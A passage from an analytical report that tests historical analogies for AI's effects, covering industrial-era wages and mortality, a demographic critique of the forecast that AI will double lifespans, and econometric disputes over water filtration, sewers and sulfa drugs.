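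Muehlhauser also looked for declines of similar size and found none. By his estimates, Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5 per cent of the world's people and the Black Death about 9.7 per cent, and neither had a lasting effect on the curves. The First World War and the 1918 influenza together killed about 4.1 per cent. He guessed that he would begin to worry seriously about a reversal of the industrial gains at a loss of about 15 per cent, a figure he got by multiplying the 4.1 per cent by four and rounding, and which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. He added that a global dictatorship might reverse the gains with far fewer deaths. Humanity can therefore recover from losing up to a tenth of its people, but history is no guide to whether it could recover from the larger losses that some researchers fear from AI.

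### How much of the early record is assumed

The flat part of the life expectancy chart is mostly an assumption. Muehlhauser drew a smooth line through the range that historians think likely, so the chart would look flat whatever happened in a particular century. The underlying estimates are local and scattered. One study of Benedictine monks in Canterbury between 1395 and 1505 gives a life expectancy of 22 years, and one of ancient China gives 22 to 35 years.

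For *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky looked for data on the quality of life, and most of what he found went back only to about 1700. He found very few estimates for the period between the first farmers and the eighteenth century. Several papers on ancient Rome argued that scholars could say little more than that life expectancy was between 20 and 30.

These gaps matter little for the size of the modern rise in life expectancy, because every regional estimate Muehlhauser found for the ancient and medieval world was below 45 years, compared with a world figure of about 73 today. They matter much more for drawing lessons from the agricultural revolution, which Muehlhauser largely left out because it predates written records. Karnofsky guesses that farming made life worse for the average person, with more hierarchy and slavery and no clear gain in health, but says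 better data could quickly change his mind. He defines transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and hardly any measurements exist for the agricultural one.

Morris's energy figures follow the most advanced regions, so a world average would probably rise less steeply. A larger weakness is that the series leave out happiness. People living today in conditions like those before industrialisation tend to report low well-being, but people also adapt to their circumstances, and Muehlhauser found it hard to say whether happiness would have followed the same curve.

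He also assumed, for convenience, that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the bend, but wrote that this was "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". Heron of Alexandria described a working steam engine in antiquity, and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because industrialisation needed other conditions too. Forecasters therefore can't use the charts to predict the effect of a single invention, even one as important as the steam engine.

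### Wages and deaths in industrial Britain

World averages don't show what happened to the people who industrialised first. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to between 1760 and 1830, but the trends in many of Muehlhauser's world measures change only between about 1800 and 1880. He suggests that industry took time to spread beyond Britain and Western Europe, and that it usually took a few decades or more to improve most people's lives in each region.

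Maw's *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* gives life expectancy in England and Wales as 25 years in 1721, 41 in 1826 and 40 in 1850. The 1721 figure is a poor baseline, since an epidemic can depress a single year's figure, but the two later figures suggest that progress had stalled. The major gains came much later, with life expectancy reaching 60 in the 1920s and 80 in the 1990s.

Figures for particular places around 1840 are more revealing. Maw takes them from work by the historians Szreter and Mooney (1998) and Davenport (2021).

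| Place | Life expectancy around 1840 (years) | Years below rural Surrey |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 25 | 20 |
| Liverpool | 26 | 19 |
| Glasgow | 27 | 18 |
| Bristol | 29 | 16 |
| Leeds | 35 | 10 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 9 |
| London | 37 | 8 |
| Rural Surrey | 45 | 0 |

A baby born in Manchester, the leading factory town, could expect to live 20 years less than one born in rural Surrey. Crowding in towns that had outgrown their water supplies and drains is a likelier cause than the factories themselves, since life expectancy was much higher in the industrial towns of Birmingham and Leeds than in the major ports of Bristol and Liverpool.

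Migration to towns can also stall national life expectancy while conditions improve everywhere. Suppose one baby in five is born in a town, where life expectancy is 27, and the rest in the countryside, where it is 43. The national figure is about 40. If the towns' share of births then doubles while life expectancy rises by three years in both places, the national figure is still about 40. Migration may therefore partly explain the stall between 1826 and 1850. However, British men became shorter on average during the Industrial Revolution, a sign of poor food or illness in childhood, which suggests that health did get worse. This evidence is imperfect because the measurements often come from military recruits and people receiving poor relief.

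Average income per person in Britain grew much faster than workers' real wages (wages adjusted for prices). The historian Charles Feinstein estimated that real wages rose only slowly until at least the 1860s. The economic historian Robert Allen named the early decades of this gap "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the lives of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. When output per worker grows faster than wages, a larger share of income goes to the owners of land and capital. For example, if output per worker grew by 1 per cent a year for 50 years and wages by 0.25 per cent, the workers' share of income would fall by almost a third.

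Historians dispute how widely workers shared this experience. Wage records are scarcer for women than for men, and a national series combines data from very different places. Estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark, based on farm work, show wages in the north of England rising well above those in the south after about 1770. Maw concludes that national wage growth was slow because it averaged stagnant wages in the rural south with rapid growth in the industrialising north. British workers earned more than workers in most of Europe, and far more than workers in Asia.

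These points suggest that wages grew slowly partly because the south had too little industry, and that industry raised pay even for nearby farm workers. They don't remove the gap between output and wages, because the national average already includes the north. The region with the fastest-growing wages also contained Manchester and Liverpool, where lives were shortest, so a single figure for "living standards" would have missed either the wage growth or the early deaths.

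The lesson for AI is mainly about distribution. Even if AI's effects are as large as Hassabis expects, many workers could gain little for years. The British record doesn't support assuming that his tenfold speed-up would also shorten a 50-year lag in wages to five years, because wages and public health depended on employers, governments and voters as well as on the speed of the machines.

### Income and longer lives

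People in richer countries generally live longer, but lives in Britain's northern towns were very short even as wages rose. In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston compared income per person and life expectancy across countries at different dates in the twentieth century. At each date, life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and levelled off among rich ones. The whole curve also moved upwards over time, so life expectancy at a given income was higher at later dates. Preston attributed most of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to this upward movement, and a smaller part to countries becoming richer.

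A simple version of the Preston curve is

*e* = *a* + *b* · ln *y*

where *e* is life expectancy and *y* is income per person. Each doubling of income adds the same number of years, *b* · ln 2. Suppose that number is five. A country gains five years by going from $1,000 to $2,000 a head, but a country at $20,000 needs another $20,000 to gain as much. An upward movement of the curve is a rise in *a*, which covers medical knowledge, cheap treatments and public services that help people at any income.

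The long-run record is consistent with a large rise in life expectancy at a given level of income. According to Our World in Data, no country today has a life expectancy below that of the leading countries in 1800, although many countries are still poor. The correlation between income and life expectancy does not by itself prove that income lengthens lives, because healthy people also earn more.

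If the relationship between income and life expectancy holds, extra income from AI would add few years of life in rich countries, which are already on the flat part of the curve, and more in poor countries if the money reaches them. New medical knowledge could add years in both. Dario Amodei's forecast of much longer lives depends mostly on new knowledge.

### Is a second doubling "on trend"?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He argues that most progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries, such as gene editing, made perhaps once a year. He thinks such AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and so compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

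Dario Amodei expects AI to double the human lifespan. He writes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, "from ~40 years to ~75", so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he made the same argument on a panel at Davos, saying a doubling would be "not at all crazy" for anyone who thinks biologists would manage it in a century without AI.

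Amodei does not name the population behind his figures, and they fit neither the world nor the United States. His starting figure is too high for the world, where life expectancy about doubled from below 35 to about 66, and too low for the richest countries. In the United States, life expectancy rose from about 45 in 1900 to over 77 now, according to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a factor of 1.7. England and Wales had a life expectancy of 40 in 1850, half a century too early to match his figures. Some southern European countries may come closer.

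A more serious difficulty is whether the "trend" is a number of years gained or a percentage increase. A rise from 40 to 75 adds 35 years, and another century at the same pace would take life expectancy to 110. Reaching 150 would require a gain of 75 years, over twice as many. Demographers who have found steady progress have found it in years gained, not in a constant percentage. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, Oeppen and Vaupel's finding that women's life expectancy in whichever country held the record had risen by three months a year for 160 years. At that pace, the 50 to 100 years of progress that Amodei wants to compress would add between 12 and 25 years.

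Much of the twentieth-century rise in life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, a gain that can't be repeated. If 25 of every 100 people die in infancy and the rest live to 54, life expectancy is 75 × 54 ÷ 100, or about 40. Ending the infant deaths raises it to 54 without lengthening any adult life. Adults then have to live 21 years longer, a rise of 39 per cent, to bring the average to 75. Doubling life expectancy again, to 150, would require adult lives to double in length, because no infant deaths remain to prevent.

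Amodei recognises that the last century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths from disease, and that slowing ageing is a different task. He argues that smooth trends in complex things always come from adding up very different components, so human science would probably find a way to keep life expectancy rising. That is a reasonable default when the components can't be measured, but demographers have death rates for each age, and the recent ones show that improvement has slowed.

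### Signs of a slowdown

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky predicted that average life expectancy was unlikely to exceed about 85. He and his colleagues tested the prediction in 2024 using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest life expectancies. The longest-lived populations had gained six and a half years on average, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, but would have gained almost nine at the twentieth-century pace of about three years a decade.

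Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere in the study. The exceptions were South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made much of their progress only in the past 25 years. Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's team expects only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. The team also calculated that under radical life extension, meaning a continuation of the old rapid gains, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6 per cent would reach 150, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

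National averages can hide regions where life expectancy is still improving, so Bonnet and colleagues studied 450 regions of 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019. Average gains fell from 101 days a year for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 65 and 40 in the 2010s. But in the region with the highest life expectancy at the time, men's gains rose from 64 days a year to 96, while women's fell only slightly, from 56 to 48. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that lives can still get longer.

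That seems right, although Bonnet and colleagues' evidence is stronger for men. Among the leading tenth of regions, women's gains fell from 60 days a year to 44. Even the fastest of these gains fall short of the twentieth-century pace of three years a decade, or about 110 days a year. Bonnet and colleagues also link the slowdown to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which became more common in large areas of Germany and France. Those areas could add years of life expectancy by catching up with healthier regions, without any new science.

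Olshansky's figures and the regional ones measure life expectancy in a given year, which can fall in a crisis and then recover. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead estimates how long people born in each year will live, in 23 rich countries. In the country with the highest life expectancy, people born between 1900 and 1938 gained 0.46 years of life for each later year of birth. Six forecasting methods put the gain for those born between 1939 and 2000 at 0.22 to 0.29 years. At the earlier pace, people born in the leading country in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but none of the forecasts reaches 100 even for those born in 2000.

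Deaths in childhood explain much of the change, as in the simple example of 100 births. In Switzerland, often the leading country, children under five accounted for 54 per cent of the slowdown and everyone up to age 20 for 70 per cent. These shares come from recorded deaths, so they don't depend on the forecasts. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the predicted improvement at later ages, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still below the 0.52 of the earlier period.

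The researchers also tested most of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods predicted lifespans that were too short. For the leading country, the error was 13 to 79 per cent of the gap between the old trend and the new forecasts. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than some methods suggest.

### Treating ageing itself

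All these studies extrapolate from medicine as it has been, and Amodei is predicting a new kind. The difference matters because of how the risk of death rises with age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825 that adult death rates grow roughly exponentially, which gives

*m*(*x*) = *a* · e^(*bx*)

where *m* is the yearly death rate at age *x*. Here *a* sets the general level of risk and *b* sets how fast it climbs. In rich countries the rate doubles about every eight years, so *b* is about 0.087.

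Better treatment of diseases mainly lowers *a*. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a person of 78 would have the risk that a person of 70 has now, and people would live about eight years longer. Each further halving would add another eight years, so adding 75 years would take more than nine halvings, which means cutting death rates at every age to less than a six-hundredth of their present level. Halving *b*, so that the risk doubled only every 16 years, would have a far larger effect, raising life expectancy from 78 to about 140.

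Amodei and Olshansky agree that further large gains in life expectancy depend on slowing ageing. Olshansky and his colleagues wrote that radical life extension "remains implausible" in long-lived countries unless new technologies act on ageing itself. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on the biology of ageing, mainly to give people more healthy years. The two men disagree about whether there is good reason to expect such technologies soon. Olshansky regards continued radical life extension as an untested hypothesis, while Amodei expects AI to supply the missing science within a decade of its arrival.

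As biological evidence, Amodei notes that existing drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent with limited ill effects, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The rat result is relevant, but a 50 per cent increase on his own figure of 75 years gives only about 112. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a drug could make a human do so.

Amodei thinks researchers most need reliable biomarkers, measurable signs of how fast a person is ageing, so that trials do not have to wait decades for subjects to die. AI might help find such biomarkers. But a drug could improve a marker without slowing ageing, and the surest way to rule that out is to follow people for a long time. Amodei acknowledges this risk, and that nobody may be able to tell within 5 to 10 years whether the human lifespan has doubled.

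So far, national statistics show no sign of slower ageing. William Mair, a biologist quoted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), points out that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 while the maximum lifespan did not. If a treatment slowed ageing, death rates among people in their seventies and eighties would begin to climb more slowly with age long before anyone turned 150.

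## City studies of clean water and sewers

Long-run statistics show when deaths fell but seldom why. Clean water is one of the few cases where economists can study the cause, because American cities built their waterworks in different years. Comparing cities that had filtered their water with cities that had not yet done so gives some idea of what would have happened without filtration. Three teams have used natural experiments of this kind, and two of them reached very different answers from largely the same records.

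### How filters, chlorine and sewers stop disease

Typhoid, cholera and much infant diarrhoea spread when microbes in one person's excrement reach another person's mouth. Public health specialists list the routes as five Fs: fluids, fingers, flies, food and fields. Alsan and Goldin (2019), in *Watersheds in Child Mortality*, point out that waterworks and sewers interrupt these routes at different points.

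Waterworks can clean drinking water by passing it through beds of sand, which hold back most of the microbes, or by adding chlorine, which kills them at a much lower cost. Lawrence, Massachusetts, drew its water from the heavily polluted Merrimack River. A sand filter there cut the average bacterial count from 10,800 per cubic centimetre to 110, according to Alsan and Goldin (2015), the working-paper version of the study. Elsewhere in the state, engineers preferred to store spring floodwater in reservoirs until the bacteria starved.

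None of this stops flies from carrying microbes from a privy to food. Sewers do, because they take the excrement away, and they can also keep it out of wells and rivers. But sewers need piped water to flush them, and a sewer that empties into a river carries the microbes to the next town downstream.

A made-up example shows why one measure alone may do little. Suppose a child has a 60 per cent chance of catching an infection from water in one summer and, independently, a 60 per cent chance of catching it from flies, hands or food. The chance of escaping both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so 84 children in 100 fall ill. Closing one route prevents only 24 of those cases, because 60 children still fall ill through the other, while closing both prevents all 84. Economists call two measures complements when their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

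### Thirteen cities with filters and chlorine

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, studied 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936. They assumed that the exact year in which a city's plant opened was close to accidental, and telephoned individual waterworks to check the dates. Their equation for the death rate *m* in a given city and year was, in outline,

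ln *m* = city effect + year effect + city trend + *β*₁*F* + *β*₂*C* + *β*₃*FC* + other controls

*F* is 1 once the city filters its water and 0 before, and *C* is defined the same way for chlorine. The city effect accounts for lasting differences between cities, the year effect for events that affected all of them, and the trend for a city already improving at its own pace. The other controls include the make-up of the population and the city's death rates in the previous five years. *β*₁ then measures the drop in deaths when filtering starts, beyond what one would expect from the city's own history and the other cities.

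Cutler and Miller estimated *β*₁ at −0.16, *β*₂ at −0.02 and *β*₃ at 0.05, which add up to −0.13. Deaths fell by 30 per cent over the period, so they divided 0.13 by 0.30 and attributed 43 per cent of the fall to clean water. For infants the share was 74 per cent. Goldin noticed that this calculation divided a change in logarithms by a percentage change. A change of −0.13 in the logarithm is a fall of 12.2 per cent, since e^(−0.13) is 0.878. The Cutler and Miller *Erratum* therefore lowered the shares to 41 per cent for all deaths and 59 per cent for infants.

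By Cutler and Miller's figures, the fall in typhoid caused by clean water made up only 1.7 per cent of the fall in all deaths, and waterborne diseases together made up about 5 per cent. Much of the rest came from diseases that people do not usually catch from water: pneumonia (8 per cent), tuberculosis (5), meningitis (4) and diphtheria (3). Clean water could plausibly have reduced these deaths too, because intestinal infections may leave people too weak to survive the next illness. Hiram Mills, the engineer behind the Lawrence filter, had noticed in the 1890s that deaths from other causes also fell when a city cleaned its water. Filters also had no clear effect on cancer or diabetes, which gives the estimates some support. But the estimates imply that filtering a city's water cut diphtheria deaths by 47 per cent, which is hard to believe of a disease that spreads mainly by coughs and close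 contact. Something else may have been improving in those cities at the same time.

### Why the reanalysis found smaller effects

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, extended the study to 25 cities and the years 1900 to 1940, and added sewage treatment plants and bacterial standards for milk. Filtration was associated with an 11 to 12 per cent fall in infant deaths, and nothing else they studied appeared to have contributed. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019) describes how they returned to the original 13 cities and changed the analysis one step at a time to find out why their results were so different.

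Data errors account for nearly all of the change for infants. Of the 410 infant death counts in the original data, 79 were wrong. A few were copying errors, such as 865 deaths in Milwaukee in 1926 instead of 856. The serious mistake affected nine cities between 1910 and 1917. Cutler and Miller had multiplied the deaths of white and non-white infants by each group's share of the population before adding them. In a hypothetical city with 900 white and 100 non-white infant deaths and a population split 90 to 10, this gives 820 deaths instead of 1,000. A false drop like this can be mistaken for the effect of a new filter. With the correct counts, the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths falls from 35 per cent to 12 per cent, and both teams accept the correction.

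Surveys from around 1920 found that only about half of surviving American babies were living on breast milk alone at six months. Many of the others drank cow's milk mixed with water, and the government advised mothers to give a crying baby water between feeds. This evidence counts against Cutler and Miller (2020), who argued in *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”* that a smaller effect on infants was unsurprising because mothers of the time breastfed exclusively.

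The dispute over total deaths is about how to estimate population. Death rates depend on population, which the Census Bureau counted only every ten years. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used the death rates the Bureau had published at the time, which assumed that each city was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. Detroit was growing much faster. The Bureau's method put its 1917 population at about 600,000, whereas a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. Its death rate that year was therefore 1,894 per 100,000 by the first method and 1,405 by the second. Cutler and Miller switched to the straight line after 1917, so Detroit's death rate would have appeared to fall by about a quarter even if its residents' health had not changed.

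Using straight-line population estimates throughout cuts the estimated effect of filtration on all deaths from 12 per cent to about 8 per cent. Cutler and Miller replied that neither method is right, since neither allows for the war or the 1918 influenza, and that the correct one would require yearly migration figures that nobody has. They are right about this, but the straight-line method at least uses the 1920 census, which the Bureau's clerks did not yet have. Anderson and colleagues devoted their last published reply to this point, and their argument seems stronger.

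Opening dates involve more judgment. Philadelphia opened its filter plants one after another between 1902 and 1909, ending with the largest, at Torresdale. Anderson and colleagues dated the city's filtration to 1906. Cutler and Miller first used 1908 and later preferred 1909, which is reasonable given how much of the city's water came from Torresdale. Anderson and colleagues also counted some first years as fractions, so a plant that ran for three months scored 0.25, while Cutler and Miller scored any such year as 1. Filtration is estimated to cut total deaths by 12 per cent with Cutler and Miller's 2005 dates and by 9 per cent with Anderson and colleagues' dates, but rounding the part-years up to 1 raises the second estimate to 14 per cent.

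Cutler and Miller then ran their equation with all 8,192 possible combinations of the two sets of dates, and every result fell within the margin of error of their own estimate. This is weaker support than it sounds, because that margin is wide, from roughly 2 to 21 per cent.

The choice of method also affects the results. The table shows the changes Anderson and colleagues made to get from Cutler and Miller's analysis to their own. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

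| Change to the analysis | Estimated cut in all deaths from filtration |
|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller's method, with errors corrected and 1909 for Philadelphia | 13% |
| Weight cities by population and leave out past death rates | 9.5% |
| Allow for sewage treatment, milk rules and other water projects | 8.0% |
| Count population by the same method in every year | 7.5% |
| Revise the dates, add years to 1940, add 12 cities | 2.3–4.1% |

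How much each change matters depends on the order in which they are made. Population counts make little difference here because earlier changes had already shrunk the estimate, but they make a large difference when applied directly to Cutler and Miller's equation. Leaving out the separate trend for each city also more than halves the original estimate, from 12.5 to 5.6 per cent. Cutler's 2018 study with Catillon and Getzen left out those trends and put the effect at about 4 per cent.

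Cutler and Miller (2022) still attribute 38 per cent of the fall in total deaths to filtration, but that figure depends on both their population method and their trends. Changing only the population method lowers filtration's share to roughly a quarter, and Anderson and colleagues' last estimates put it at 8 to 14 per cent. The estimate varies too much across defensible choices to support a precise claim, and the better-founded choices mostly make it smaller.

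Every team that has studied filtration found that it cut typhoid deaths sharply, and it probably prevented about one in nine infant deaths. *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary by Anderson, Charles and Rees, reports that chlorination had no visible effect on deaths among white infants between 1906 and 1938 but reduced deaths among Black infants by 9 per cent. This may be because Black families had been less able to boil their water or because their children were less well nourished.

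### Water and sewers around Boston

The reanalysis included sewage treatment plants, but American cities had built many of their sewers in the nineteenth century, before its data begin. Alsan and Goldin studied this earlier period by following 60 Massachusetts towns and cities from 1880 to 1920, while the state was building a shared sewer network and water supply for the Boston area. They left out Boston, which had started the project and so had chosen its own timing.

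The other towns had little control over when they were connected. State law required every town in the harbour's watershed to join the sewer district and pay for it. The order of connection depended on the terrain and the distance to the sea, and quicksand and boulders caused unpredictable delays. Towns could choose whether to take the new water, but not when it would arrive. These towns provide a better natural experiment than the filtration studies, in which each city decided when to build.

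Clean water or sewers alone had small effects. Together they reduced deaths of children under five by 23 per cent, about a third of the whole decline in the towns that got both. The logarithm of child deaths fell by an average of 0.79 in the 15 towns that received both and 0.53 in the towns that received neither. The difference of 0.26 almost exactly matches the full analysis's estimate. About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have happened without these pipes, though some of it may have come from the state's help to all its towns in protecting their water.

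The pattern of deaths fits the mechanism better here than in the 13-city study. Annual deaths from stomach and bowel diseases fell by 4.4 per 1,000 children under five, compared with 1.8 for respiratory diseases. Deaths from tuberculosis and deaths above age five showed no clear change. Child deaths fell quickly once a town had both systems, then kept falling as more houses were connected to the sewers.

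The NBER summary reports that in the big cities, filters reduced deaths from diarrhoea by 15 per cent in the cooler months but had almost no effect from June to September, when most of these deaths occurred. Filters did not protect against flies and spoiled food, which were summer problems. The lack of sewers may also explain the difference, since in the Boston area clean water and sewers together saved more children in the warm half of the year than in the cold half.

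The gains were larger in towns with many Irish-born residents, a poor and marginalised group at the time. Child deaths there fell by about 30 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in towns with many British-born residents. These results depend on counting every town equally. The effects shrank when Alsan and Goldin gave more weight to large towns, which they attributed to the faster-growing small towns having had the most to gain.

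The cost was modest. Alsan and Goldin estimate that the two systems prevented 440 child deaths in the 15 towns in 1910. The towns' sewer charges that year were about $300,000, or 89 cents per resident. That is $682 per life saved, roughly a factory worker's annual pay. This figure excludes the cost of the water project and the benefits to everyone over five.

### McKeown, Szreter and the part that pipes do not explain

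If water and sewer pipes account for a third of the fall in child deaths around Boston, and water filters for much less of the fall in total deaths elsewhere, most of the decline in both cases had other causes. Anderson, Charles and Rees name nutrition and income as possibilities. Thomas McKeown, a British physician, had already argued for these causes at length, most fully in *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976).

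McKeown argued by elimination, using the causes of death that officials in England and Wales had registered since the mid-nineteenth century. Medicine could not explain the decline in mortality, since deaths from tuberculosis, the largest single contributor, had been falling for decades before any drug could cure it. Sanitation could explain the decline of cholera and typhoid but not that of airborne diseases, which made up a larger share. Some microbes may have become less dangerous, and he accepted this for scarlet fever. He concluded that people had become more resistant to disease, and he thought this was because they ate better. His argument depends on having considered every possible cause, and he had little direct evidence about diets.

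The historian Simon Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had misread the registers. Deaths recorded as bronchitis, pneumonia and influenza had risen while those recorded as tuberculosis fell. Doctors may have been relabelling cases, so airborne diseases as a whole may have declined less than McKeown believed. Better food should also have protected people against pneumonia. Szreter thought the timing favoured public health as well, because urban death rates stayed high in mid-century while wages were rising, and fell when councils began to spend heavily on water, sewers and housing inspection. In his view, economic growth did not lengthen lives until local politicians acted to make it do so.

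The Boston results support Szreter on young children, but American evidence on tuberculosis supports him less. Campaigners isolated patients in sanatoriums, banned spitting in public and made doctors report cases, and the death rate fell from 194 per 100,000 in 1900 to 71 in 1930. Anderson and colleagues examined more than 500 municipalities up to 1917 and concluded that the campaign had contributed little to the fall. Neither account easily explains why infant mortality in England and Wales stayed at about 150 per 1,000 until around 1900, even though wages had been rising and councils had been laying sewers for decades. No study has yet measured food, housing and sanitation together in a way that could show how much each contributed.

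### Sanitation as an analogy for AI

Even so, sanitation passes the first part of the test for an analogy, because it caused some of the fall in deaths and researchers understand how. But little of that mechanism applies to AI.

Filters and chlorine targeted bacteria, which engineers could count. Engineers at Lawrence could therefore tell that the filter worked without waiting for death rates to change. AI has no single target, though some medical uses of it might. If an AI system helped find a vaccine, for example, it would act through the vaccine, so vaccines would be a better comparison than water treatment.

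The size of the gain does not carry over either. If a quarter of children die before age five, a 23 per cent fall in those deaths saves nearly six children in every 100. If each of them lives 50 more years, life expectancy rises by about three years. Where only four children in 1,000 die, the same percentage fall adds less than a month. The comparison is still relevant to countries without clean water and sewers. UNICEF counted 2.5 billion people without decent sanitation in 2014, but they mostly lack pipes and the money to lay them.

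Boston's history is also a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because Boston had to build its water and sewer systems, while AI reaches its users over networks that already exist. A commission recommended a drainage system in 1876, the first regional sewers opened in the 1890s, and the new water did not flow until January 1898. Once a town had both water and sewers, child deaths fell almost immediately, without the long period people needed to learn to use electricity. Boston's slow pace of construction is relevant where AI depends on new physical works, as it would if it helped run a city's water supply.

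Sanitation is more useful for thinking about distribution. Families got clean water from the tap whether or not they knew about bacteria, and they benefited from their neighbours' sewers as well as their own. Poor and excluded groups benefited most from chlorination and from the Boston works. This result depended on public authorities supplying everyone on the network, as well as on low cost. Much of AI reaches people only if they or their employer choose to use it, and private companies rather than cities lead its development. AI could plausibly have a similar levelling effect if governments or public hospitals provided it on similar terms, but selling it to those who can pay gives no reason to expect one.

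Massachusetts's method of paying for sewers is relevant to whether the risks of AI can be managed. A town that dumped its waste in a river saved money while the towns downstream fell ill, so each town had little reason to build a proper sewer on its own. The state solved this by forcing all of them to join a shared system and pay for it. AI developers face a similar incentive when a precaution costs them money and mostly protects other people, and the equivalent solution would be compulsory rules with shared costs. The comparison is limited because one legislature governed the whole watershed, whereas an AI system can do harm in countries that have no authority over its developer.

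Even in Massachusetts, industry won exceptions. In 1878 the state banned dumping excrement into rivers and ponds that supplied drinking water. After manufacturers objected, the law left out three of the most polluted rivers, including the Merrimack, which supplied drinking water to the city of Lawrence.

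## Studies of sulfa drugs, antibiotics and vaccines

Effective medicines against infection arrived decades after the first water filters and sewers, when American deaths from infection had already fallen a long way. McKeown used this timing to argue that medicine had contributed little to the decline. Later research found a clearer role for medicines. Penicillin's history is the closest past case to what Amodei expects AI to do for biology.

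### What the medicines do and when they arrived

Antibacterial drugs attack some part of a bacterium that human cells lack. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, which makes the bacteria burst as they grow. Sulfa drugs, a family of synthetic chemicals introduced slightly earlier, stop bacteria from making folic acid, a vitamin that people get from food. Neither has any effect on viruses. Vaccines expose the immune system to a harmless version or fragment of a microbe so that the body responds quickly if it later encounters the real one. They can also protect people who never receive them, because a microbe dies out when it reaches too few susceptible people.

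American doctors had sulfa drugs from about 1937, penicillin for civilians from about 1945, and the first tuberculosis drugs in the years after that. Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), in *Trends in Infectious Disease Mortality in the United States*, tallied deaths from infection for each year from 1900 to 1996. The death rate fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 283 in 1937, and then to 36 in 1980. About two thirds of the fall therefore came before doctors had sulfa drugs or penicillin.

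But the decline sped up just as the drugs arrived. The death rate had been falling by 2.8 per cent a year, and from 1938 to 1952 it fell by 8.2 per cent a year. At the old pace it would have been about 185 per 100,000 in 1952, but it was below 80. If medicines caused the whole difference, they account for roughly a seventh of the total fall between 1900 and 1980. That estimate could be too high, since incomes also rose quickly in the 1940s, or too low, since the earlier decline might have slowed without new drugs.

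John and Sonja McKinlay reached a smaller figure in 1977. For each of the main infections, they noted the year an effective drug or vaccine appeared and measured how much of the decline in deaths came afterwards. They concluded that these medical measures explained perhaps 3.5 per cent of the fall in the total American death rate since 1900. Their figure is lower partly because it is a share of the decline in deaths from all causes, including those that no antibiotic could prevent. Their method also leaves out benefits outside the listed diseases, such as operations that surgeons would not risk without antibiotics.

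By the middle of the twentieth century, few deaths from infection were left for new drugs to prevent. ContagionLive's *Researchers highlight trends in infectious disease mortality in the US* describes a later study in which deaths from infection fell until 1950 and then levelled off. Infections caused only 5.4 per cent of American deaths between 1980 and 2014.

### What sulfa drugs added

The best evidence on the effect of a single class of medicine comes from a study of sulfa drugs, *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010). Sulfa drugs were the first effective treatment for several infections, and they became available quickly across the United States. The paper uses diseases that the drugs could not treat, such as tuberculosis, as a comparison group for those they could, just as the water studies used unfiltered cities.

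Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that deaths from a treatable disease fall from 100 to 60 while deaths from the comparison disease fall from 100 to 80. Without the drug, deaths from the treatable disease would presumably have fallen to 80 as well, so the drug cut them by a quarter. This assumes that deaths from both diseases would have followed the same path without the drug, which could be false if one of the diseases developed a milder strain.

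Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that between 1937 and 1943 sulfa drugs cut deaths of mothers in childbirth by 24 to 36 per cent, deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32 per cent and deaths from scarlet fever by 52 to 65 per cent, but deaths from all causes by only 2 to 3 per cent. If a disease causes 8 per cent of all deaths, a drug that cuts deaths from it by a quarter lowers total deaths by 2 per cent.

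Sulfa drugs raised American life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years. CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* puts the gain over the whole century at 29.2 years, so sulfa drugs supplied about 2 per cent of it. The drugs' contribution came within six years, during which they alone raised life expectancy at between a quarter and two fifths of the century's average yearly rate. This small, well-supported estimate is useful to keep in mind when someone predicts that one medical breakthrough will add decades to life expectancy.

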